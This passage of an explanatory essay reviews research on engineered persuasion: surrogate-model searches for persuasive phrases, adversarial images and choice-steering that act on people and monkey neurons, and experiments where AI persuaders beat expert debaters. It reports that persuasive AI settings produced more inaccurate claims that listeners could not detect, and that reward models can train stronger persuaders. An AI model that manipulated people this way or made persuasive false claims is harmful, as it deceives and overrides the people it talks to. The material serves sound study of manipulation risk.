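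An attacker might try to fix this by tuning the surrogate until its answers look more human. Li and Ji tried this by showing each model examples from similar respondents. Individual answers became more accurate in all three models, but the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine cases. In the worst of these, the error in predicting action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt that asked the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the overall error in effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But an attacker would have to run experiments on people to learn which prompt was better. All three models were small and older, so the best current models may do better.

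Simulating one particular person is harder still. Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between person and twin was only 0.20, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about who answers higher or lower. For twins built from only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, it was 0.145. The twins' answers estimated the whole group's average about as accurately as a sample of ten real people would, whereas detecting a one-point difference took 10,000 people. Some of the twins' errors might cancel out when comparing two versions, but Li and Ji's results suggest that an attacker can't rely on this.

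The magic phrase would be an especially difficult case, because everything depends on the exact words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when slight changes of wording greatly changed the meaning, models responded differently from people, even CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. The phrase would also be an extreme example of an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, because it would do nothing until all three words were in place. Interactions are harder to reproduce than simple effects. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated questioning, reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

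A longer search is also more likely to mislead the attacker, because the more phrases they test on a surrogate, the higher the best useless one tends to score through error alone. Suppose the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine points, and the attacker tries 10,000 phrases, none of which has any effect. The best of them will score about 35 points on average. The six-day search at the start of the section avoided this problem only because its surrogate was perfect.

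Imperfect surrogates can still save a lot of work by filtering candidates. Suppose one narrows the 10,000 candidates for each position in the phrase to 100, and keeps the right word half the time. The attacker then needs 3 million human trials instead of 300 million, but all three correct words remain on the lists only one time in eight. Many attackers would accept that loss of reliability for a hundredfold reduction in trials. Others have trained models directly to persuade, which moves part of the search into the training.

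Surrogates also improve when researchers train them on more human data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and got better predictions for studies outside the training data. The responses came from about 400,000 real people, but an attacker can reuse such a dataset without recruiting anyone.

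For now, good surrogates are much slower than the one in the example. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes AI twins of people on its survey panel. For one survey, Pew simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 participants because running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost too much. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which the twins came within five points of the real answers, and the lists for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differ. Without a human survey to check against, an attacker wouldn't know which model was accurate on which question.

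### When the best persuasion is hard to compute

The difficulty of the computation might protect people. If finding the best way to persuade someone would take any computer too long, better surrogates might not help. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that the problem is sometimes this hard in a model that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. One defendant in three is guilty. With no further information, the judge acquits everyone and is right two thirds of the time. The prosecutor can find out who is guilty, and announces in advance a policy of calling every guilty defendant and just under half of the innocent ones "guilty". The judge knows the policy, but slightly more than half of the defendants called guilty are guilty, so convicting them is the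 rational choice. The prosecutor gets convictions in just under two thirds of cases instead of none, and the judge is still right about two thirds of the time.

Dughmi and Xu asked how hard it is to compute the best policy when the receiver has many options, such as an investor choosing among stocks on the advice of a broker with interests of his own. The answer depends on how the options' payoffs vary:

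- If the payoffs are independent and all follow the same probability distribution, a computer can find the exact optimum in polynomial time, which means that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. When payoffs are never negative, an even simpler policy that treats each option separately achieves at least 63% of the optimum.
- If the payoffs are independent but each option has its own distribution, calculating how much the best policy would achieve is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.
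- If the payoffs are related in any way at all, and the sender can only draw random examples of them, there is still an efficient method that comes within any chosen margin ε of the optimum. In return, the receiver must be willing to follow advice that may be worse than another option by up to ε.

An efficient search can still require many examples. With ten options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1, Dughmi and Xu's proof uses about 1.5 billion. But that number grows far more slowly with the number of options than an exponential search would.

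The hardness result is weak protection because it concerns the exact optimum, and a broker who can get within 1% of that has little reason to look for something better. The third result also applies to the hard case, so a near-optimal policy is available even where the exact value is too hard to compute. Hardness also appears only as the number of options grows, and a judge choosing between conviction and acquittal has two.

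It is also a worst-case result. Dughmi and Xu proved it by constructing persuasion problems that encode a difficult counting problem, and ordinary persuasion problems may be much easier. A cipher is useless if only a few special keys are hard to find, so cryptographers look for systems in which almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find. Nobody has shown that human minds have a similar property.

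The model also doesn't cover capture. Its receiver is perfectly rational, knows the sender's policy, and follows the advice only when doing so is in his own interest, to within ε. Real people make mistakes that this receiver never would, and an attacker may find those mistakes easier to exploit.

### Which costs will fall?

Computing gets cheaper quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Surrogates of people might not follow the same trend. If they did, a search that costs a million times too much today would become affordable in about 6 years if prices fell tenfold each year, or about 9 years if they fell fivefold. The eight-word phrase is 10^20 times harder to find by blind search than the three-word one. Closing that gap would take 20 to 29 years at the same rates,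 and such a trend is unlikely to last that long.

Human trials don't get faster as computing gets cheaper. If a message takes a minute to read, 20,000 readers will still spend a total of about 330 hours on it, even when computing is a million times cheaper. Cheaper computing reduces the number of human trials needed only if it makes the surrogates more accurate.

An attacker with a large audience can run the trials in parallel. A platform with 100 million daily users could complete the 300 million trials for the noisy three-word phrase in three days by showing each user one trial a day. Other attackers would have serious difficulty recruiting that many people, so controlling an audience may help an attacker more than having a faster computer.

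Even a huge audience can't speed up a search in which each step depends on the result of the last. If a message needs a month to take effect, and the attacker needs 50 rounds of adjustment to perfect it, the search takes more than four years.

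## What have engineered images, sounds and choices done to people?

In 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent Japanese children to hospital. It showed an explosion as red and blue flashes, about twelve a second, for a few seconds. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, this kind of flicker can make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire in step, and this synchronized firing can spread and become a seizure. Roughly one person in 4,000 has the condition, and it is most common in children and teenagers.

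At that rate, a flickering screen shown to a million people could cause seizures in at most about 250 of them. Longer exposure raises the risk, so a viewer can avoid a seizure by turning away in time. Flicker can harm people, but it doesn't direct what they think or do.

By contrast, laboratory experiments have steered most kinds of viewer towards an answer the experimenter chose, but that answer is usually trivial, such as "cat".

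### Mistakes at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues altered some pictures of cats so that a neural network would classify them as dogs, and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. They showed 38 participants altered and unaltered pictures, each for less than a tenth of a second. Ten patterns of random noise followed each picture to cut short further processing of it, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to say which of the two things it showed.

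Any alteration might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so the team also added the same alteration upside down as a control. This hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the alteration the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants. Accuracy was lower with the alteration the right way up than upside down in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of categories they worked on.

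In another version of the task, both available answers were wrong. People saw, for example, a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the alteration carried some information about that animal. The bias was statistically reliable only when they answered quickly.

More viewing time removes most of the deception. Elsayed and colleagues found that the alterations generally didn't change what people saw when they could look as long as they liked. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people misjudged 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Some of that gap may come from alterations that covered a part of the animal that helps people identify it.

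Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for a weaker effect that might survive long viewing. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like some target. For example, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. People chose the same version as the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, the smallest alteration changed no brightness value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With that alteration, people chose the targeted version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

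The effect therefore persists even when people have unlimited time, but the task makes it easy to detect. The two photographs are almost identical, so participants have nothing else to base their choice on. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors.

A two-point bias could still matter to someone with a large audience. If ten million people faced a perfect toss-up, it would change the outcome for about 200,000 of them, but few decisions people care about are that evenly balanced. Veerabadran and colleagues also raise the possibility that a similar alteration could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. Their experiments only covered things like cats, clocks and bottles, so they don't show whether it could.

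### Guessing what a machine sees

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can tell what a network will mistake an image for. They began with 48 abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Two hundred people saw each pattern with the network's label and a random label, and tried to pick the network's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

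In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels, and about nine in ten agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) pointed out that two matches in 48 trials were enough to count as above chance. On average, participants matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half the patterns or more.

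Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using superficial clues. The network called one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a volcano. If the other labels are "pretzel" and "penguin", a person can choose "volcano" by thinking of lava. So the team offered lighter, missile and table lamp as alternatives, since these might also contain an orange curve. Across ten patterns, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way, and chance was 25%.

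The experiments suggest that people and networks use some of the same features, but fewer than the original results implied. They don't demonstrate capture, or even deception. The participants didn't mistake the patterns for bagels, and more time to study a pattern would presumably improve their guesses without changing their beliefs.

### Turning a dog into any of eight other animals

Researchers can make a neural network robust by training it on altered images until small changes no longer fool it. Larger changes still can, but people often see something recognizable in them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used such networks to design images for people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023).

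The researchers recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine labels (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect). With the largest alteration in the main comparison, they failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers altered images to make people see a particular animal, participants chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Alterations of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect.

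The method didn't depend on carefully chosen photographs. People named the targeted animal 55% of the time when the starting images were pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were pure visual noise.

The disruption was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 milliseconds or 800. This is a much stronger result than Elsayed's, because 800 milliseconds is long enough to see a picture properly. The result doesn't show what people would say after a minute.

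The search also needed little computing power. Training a robust network took about eight days on four graphics processors, after which a single processor could produce 100 altered images in five minutes. The network needed no answers from people to do this, so for the narrow goal of changing which animal someone names, it replaced thousands of human trials. It was an imperfect substitute, since people typically needed alterations about twice as strong as a similar network did.

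Not every robust network reliably predicts how people will categorize an image, though. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a test with 1,008 images. For each image, one robust network confidently chose one category and another chose a different one. Sixty people who judged the images largely agreed with one another, which suggests the images weren't meaningless to them, but their answers matched each of the four networks no more often than chance. An attacker would have had no good reason to trust any of these networks on images where they disagreed.

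Even at its strongest, the effect changes only how people label a picture. The participants had to pick one of the nine animals, had no reason to resist, and lost nothing by being wrong.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Researchers dispute whether any of these images is a true adversarial example for people. Wichmann and Geirhos think that such examples almost certainly don't exist. They start from the definition used for machines. Let x be any photograph that a viewer classifies correctly, and let t be any other category. The viewer is vulnerable if, for every such x and t, some alteration δ that changes no pixel value by more than a small limit ε makes the viewer classify x + δ as t.

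When ε, the size of the alteration, is only 1% of the brightness range, an ordinary network will mistake a photograph of bananas for a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the alteration. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no alteration of that size will make a person see a crocodile. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that tiny changes can't move an object's outline.

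They also argue that three kinds of image don't count:

- Hard images, such as a badly lit photograph, which people would misjudge without any alteration.
- Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit.
- Visual illusions, which depend on a particular arrangement of shapes and can't be added to an arbitrary picture.

On this view, Elsayed's experiment falls short because people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered pictures, and because the categories were similar. Mistaking a spider for a snake is a much smaller error than mistaking a banana for a crocodile. Zhou and Firestone's participants were predicting a machine's mistake, not making it themselves.

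Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test that would change their minds. People would view a picture in the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value altered by more than 1%, and be forced to choose between banana and crocodile. Gaziv's experiment meets the conditions on time and position, and nearly meets the requirement that the method work for any picture and any target, but it doesn't meet the limit on the size of the alteration. On a scale of 0 to 255, 1% is about 2.5 steps. Gaziv limited the total alteration, which would allow every value to shift by about 20 steps at once, nearly eight times as much.

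| Experiment | Change allowed, in steps of 255 | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest alteration | 2 | unlimited | 52% chose the targeted picture of a pair (chance 50%) |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 20, if spread evenly | 200 ms | 60% named the targeted animal (chance 11%) |

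The only alteration in the table small enough for the crocodile test shifted people's choices by just two points, and they only had to compare two pictures. So these experiments don't refute the conjecture. But the 1% limit is a convention from research on machines, and an attacker doesn't have to keep to it. A change of twenty steps is less than a quarter of the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, and random changes of that size don't usually stop people from recognising things.

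A smaller alteration may be enough for some pictures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of at most 8 steps, a common limit in tests of machines, fairly often also changed what people saw. People overwhelmingly took an altered house for a road, and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. The pictures were CIFAR-100 thumbnails, only 32 pixels wide, so people had little detail to judge by. Small changes may also have been enough because a sea and a mountain have more in common than a banana and a crocodile.

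In defense of human adversarial examples, Elsayed and colleagues also object to the common requirement that the alteration be invisible. An alteration that changes what a person sees is visible by definition, so the requirement would rule out human examples without any experiment. Their definition requires only that the image cause a mistake.

That raises the question of who decides what counts as a mistake. When a network calls a banana a crocodile, people can correct it. Elsayed and colleagues check the answers of hurried people against those of people with unlimited time. But if everyone still sees a road in the altered house after looking for as long as they like, nobody is left to correct them, and it may be more accurate to say that the researchers have drawn a road.

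Whether a picture has captured anyone depends on the same question. If a longer look corrects the error, the picture went against the person's considered judgement only for a moment. If the person reaches the same answer after a longer look, they are judging normally and the picture itself has changed. An attacker can still exploit a brief error when the victim has no time for a second look, as may be true of a driver reading a road sign.

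### The same picture for different people

Most of these images rely on what people's visual systems have in common. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit differences between individuals instead. They generated about 20,000 images of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to neural networks, such as a shape halfway between a 3 and a 5. They then collected 116,715 judgements of the images from 246 people and used each person's judgements to tune a separate network to that person. For 241 of the 246, the personal network predicted the person's answers better than a network tuned to the whole group.

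Next they brought 18 new participants into the laboratory. Each judged 500 digits, which gave the team enough data to build a network specific to that person. For each of 18 pairs of participants, the team generated about 180 digits intended to make one partner see, say, a 3 and the other a 5.

Using personal data to make the digits raised the share that split the partners between the two intended numbers by only about 3 percentage points. Among those splits, it raised the share in which each partner saw the number intended for them by about 12 percentage points. This is a real gain in control from only 500 answers per target. But an attacker rarely gets 500 careful answers from a stranger, and all of this work went into influencing how someone reads an ambiguous digit.

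### How much ordinary speech is open to illusion?

These experiments show that certain inputs exist but give little evidence of how common they are. *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* (Guan and Valiant, 2019) estimated this for one illusion, the McGurk effect, in which watching lips form one syllable changes how a listener hears another. For instance, the sound "ba" played with a video of lips forming "ga" is often heard as "da".

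Textbook demonstrations of the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's mouth changes what people hear, use a few well-chosen syllables. Guan and Valiant found that a significant fraction of words and sentences from natural speech were also susceptible to some degree. They also produced new recordings in the style of "Yanny or Laurel", a clip that people argued about online in 2018 because some heard one name and some the other.

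An attacker could therefore produce these illusions by trying ordinary sentences until one worked, without a clever search. The finding doesn't carry over to capture, because mishearing a word is far more common than obeying one. Time helps the listener less than one might expect, since the McGurk effect usually persists when people know about it and replay the clip, though they can escape it by closing their eyes.

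### Driving chosen neurons

Experiments on monkeys measure what an image does inside the brain rather than what the viewer reports. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network model of the visual system to generate images that made chosen groups of neurons in an intermediate region of the visual pathway respond unusually strongly. The images were artificial patterns that looked nothing like ordinary pictures.

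In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did something similar in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway, using barely visible changes to ordinary photographs. On the first day, they showed a monkey a set of natural images and recorded the responses of about ten small clusters of neurons. Overnight, they fitted a network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey both the original and altered versions. They ran six of these experiments on three monkeys.

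In one of them, the aim was to excite a single cluster without affecting its neighbours. Unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 impulses a second in that cluster, and altered ones produced 514 on average. Across the more general tests, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one. The team also made the pattern of activity spell out "MIT", the initials of their university, while the monkey saw a series of everyday scenes for about 180 milliseconds each.

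This experiment controlled a brain with images more precisely than any other described here, and it shows that an ordinary-looking picture can have a large, chosen effect deep in the visual system. However, the attack was noninvasive only on the second day, because the team first needed recordings from inside that particular animal's brain to fit the network. The network also predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed.

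Gaziv and colleagues searched their model for one fixed alteration that would work when laid over any photograph, but the predicted effect was generally zero. Each photograph needed its own alteration. A monkey looking around a room gets a new image several times a second, so an attacker would have to control its whole view and keep recalculating the alteration. Extra viewing time helps only if the attacker can keep this up. The team measured neurons, so their results don't show whether an animal with one very active cluster would behave differently.

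### Steering choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, targeted behaviour directly. They trained a network on records of people's choices until it could predict them, then trained a second network, the adversary, to manipulate the first. Finally, they used the adversary on real people. This is the surrogate method again, applied to sequences of rewards instead of pictures.

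In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options and sometimes received a reward. The adversary controlled when each option would give a reward, but had to make the same number of rewards available on both. People chose the adversary's target option about 70% of the time, though without manipulation they would have had no reason to prefer either. The same approach also led people to make more errors in a task where they had to hold back a button press, and it worked in a game about entrusting money to a partner.

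The adversary's 70% success rate was about 20 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, while the 60% rate for Gaziv's altered pictures was about 49 points above chance, which was 11%. The adversary's result is still closer to what an attacker wants, because the adversary influenced what people did rather than how they labeled pictures.

This kind of attack grows stronger with more contact, whereas Elsayed's weakened when people looked for longer. The adversary can do nothing before the first reward, and it needs a run of choices to build a habit and exploit it. It also has to control what the person earns throughout, which is easy in a laboratory game, fairly easy in an app and impossible with a picture on a wall. The players had no settled preference between the options, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same method could push someone away from an option they already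 wanted.

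## How far can a single conversation move someone?

People who talk about immigration or taxes usually have a settled opinion and can argue back, unlike the players in the reward game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how far a single conversation moves such people, and whether it matters if the persuader is a human or an AI. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

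### Debaters against language models

The first three experiments concerned ten policy proposals in British politics. Participants rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their attitude score. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

People can rate their attitude differently the second time even if nobody has tried to change it, so the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final attitude between people who met that persuader and people in the control group who started with the same attitude. If both groups start at 40, and the control group ends at 41 while the other group ends at 51, the effect is 10 percentage points.

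These effects are in points on the attitude scale, not percentages of people who changed their minds. An average effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move. The second pattern would look much more like capture.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people recruited online to world-championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points. The AI systems, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, beat them by 4.6 points with the AI results pooled across experiments, and by 6.0 points within the debaters' experiment.

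Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. The team recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and they had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI did.

The AI also got more people to change sides. Of those who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of them may have moved only slightly, since going from 45 to 55 counts as changing sides, and just over half of the opponents didn't change sides at all.

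### The advantage was mostly speed

After the debaters lost, the researchers gave 43 of them a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers also made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and kept its messages to about a debater's length.

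| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So the coached debaters argued about as well as the AI per message, and they lost to the unslowed AI because they wrote less and took longer.

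At these rates, a human debater in a six-turn conversation writes about 320 words and keeps the other person waiting for nine and a half minutes. The unrestricted AI writes about 1,760 words with almost no waiting, and a typical adult can read them in seven or eight minutes. People read much faster than they write, so the human writer is the bottleneck in a typed conversation.

The extra words contained more fact-checkable claims, about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and AI. Participants who talked to the slowed AI also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, both by about 12 points, while their ratings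 of how well it had understood them were only 7 points lower.

The reason more claims persuade more is less clear. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make any case look strong. A persuader who makes more claims might also be more likely to hit on one that suits the listener, in which case the fast AI gets 37 attempts per conversation instead of 12. Slowing the AI changed both the length of its messages and the wait between them, so this experiment can't show which mattered more.

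Speed alone is unlikely to turn persuasion into capture. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 for each doubling. If that rate held far outside the range anyone has tested, moving people another 13 points would take five more doublings, or nearly 1,200 claims. The AI usually uses about 48 words per claim, so each person would have to read about 56,000 words, which takes a typical adult nearly four hours.

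Humans might do better in other settings. The researchers prevented everyone from pasting text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until a reply arrived. A campaigner who could paste prepared answers would lose less time. In a spoken debate, an AI would have to talk at a speed people can follow. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with some trust.

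### Pennies for Save the Children

Agreeing with a proposal costs no money, so the fourth experiment asked for donations. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

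Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

So the AI's advantage extends from opinions to at least one small action. But the participants had only just been promised the pound, and few people disapprove of Save the Children. The experiment is much weaker evidence about large sums or actions people would normally refuse.

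### What makes a model more persuasive?

An earlier study with the same lead researcher, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The study covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

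The back-and-forth of conversation made AI more persuasive. In the British study, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Bocconi University describes an experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans in which a message of that length from a language model moved opinions by 5.8 points, about as much as one from a human.

| Change | Gain in points |
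|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3, not statistically reliable |
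| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, size did not predict persuasiveness well. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. The difference apparently arose because OpenAI had changed how it trained the newer version after the initial stage.

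Personal information added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The researchers tried three methods of using details such as the listener's age, party and reasons for their opinion, and none added more than one point. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

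The most persuasive settings also made models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

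Participants in the 2026 experiments seemed unable to notice when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Persuasion that depends on such claims fails Christiano's test, just as an ordinary lie does.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These shifts are large for one short conversation, but someone who started at 20 would typically still be below the midpoint afterwards.

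### After a month, and after ten

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants after five to ten months, usually ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

If the effect shrank each month by the same proportion as in the first, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The effect therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues. The part that lasted is also some evidence that people really changed their minds, because participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answers months later.

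The researchers found no such lasting effect on donations. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. An attacker who wants someone to act would therefore do better to ask during the conversation or soon after, or to keep in touch for weeks or months.

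### "Better than any human" and "anyone, of anything"

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the 2026 results "definitive", and for typed conversations with strangers they nearly are. But people use "superpersuasion" for much stronger abilities, and some of the disagreement about it comes from how they define the word. Some people include bribery, blackmail and deception, while others mean only talk and doubt that any amount of it could make them do something terrible.

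*Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay written in a day, separates the possibilities into a ladder:

1. Worse than a good salesman.
2. About as good as an ordinary persuasive person.
3. As good as the most charismatic leaders in history, who persuaded people to devote their lives to a cause.
4. Much stronger than any human, either by tailoring a charismatic leader's appeal to huge numbers of people at once, or by stranger means that work like hypnosis.
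5. Complete control of behaviour, for example through a noise that makes the listener's arm move.

The essay's own verdict is that anything beyond the tailored charismatic leader would be a surprise.

The experiments are hard to place on this ladder because its steps describe what a persuader can get people to do. An AI can beat every human at a modest task, such as moving someone 13 points on housing policy, and still fail at the tasks on the third step. "Better than any human" is a claim about averages, while "anyone, of anything" covers every listener and every request, so one listener who can't be persuaded is enough to disprove it.

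Believers in superpersuasion have a good argument for something in between. Some salesmen, politicians and cult leaders are extraordinarily persuasive, and each appeals to different people. An AI that could imitate all of them, and pick the right one for each listener, would persuade more people than any one of them could. It would also never get tired or lose its temper, and it could rehearse on simulated listeners first.

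How much the AI would gain depends on whether the same people fall for every persuader. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of a population. If their successes are independent, about 65% of people will fall for at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If they all win over the same credulous 10%, the total stays at 10%.

The experiments offer little support for this argument. If picking the right approach for each listener were powerful, information about the listener should have added more than half a point. Human persuaders also differed very little in skill. The standard deviation of their effects within each group in the 2026 study was only about 0.7 points. Even a debater three standard deviations above the average would have beaten it by about two points, less than half of the AI's lead.

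Believers can fairly reply that a 14-minute typed chat leaves no room for charisma, and that nobody became a cult leader that way. But if they're right, persuasion that strong depends on more than words. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that famous persuaders owed much to their situations. Rasputin influenced the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their son, and dictators had posters on every street corner. An AI doesn't get these advantages just by being clever.

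At least for text, the 2026 results count against another sceptical argument, that people must already be close to the limit of persuasiveness because evolution has long rewarded persuasive people. The ability to write 294 words in under a second, which no human has evolved, was enough to beat the experts.

Claims at the top of the ladder have much weaker support. The essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. It compares such a task to a chess game in which a superhuman program starts with only half of its pieces and loses to a mediocre player. Intelligence helps a persuader choose the best available words, but even those may not be good enough. This argument doesn't rule out the existence of such words, but it explains why results about housing policy and £1 donations should hardly raise anyone's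 estimate of the probability that they exist.

### Can anyone train a better persuader?

Sceptics also argue that nobody can train an AI to be much better at persuasion, because success is too hard to measure. A chess program improves by playing millions of games, each of which ends in a clear result. Conversations don't end that way, because nobody can directly observe whether a listener's mind has really changed. Developers would have to ask listeners, and the earlier sample-size calculation showed how many they would need to ask.

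Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model (a model that scores possible outputs) to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one.

This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, a far larger model. So a usable training signal exists, and someone with modest computing power can exploit it.

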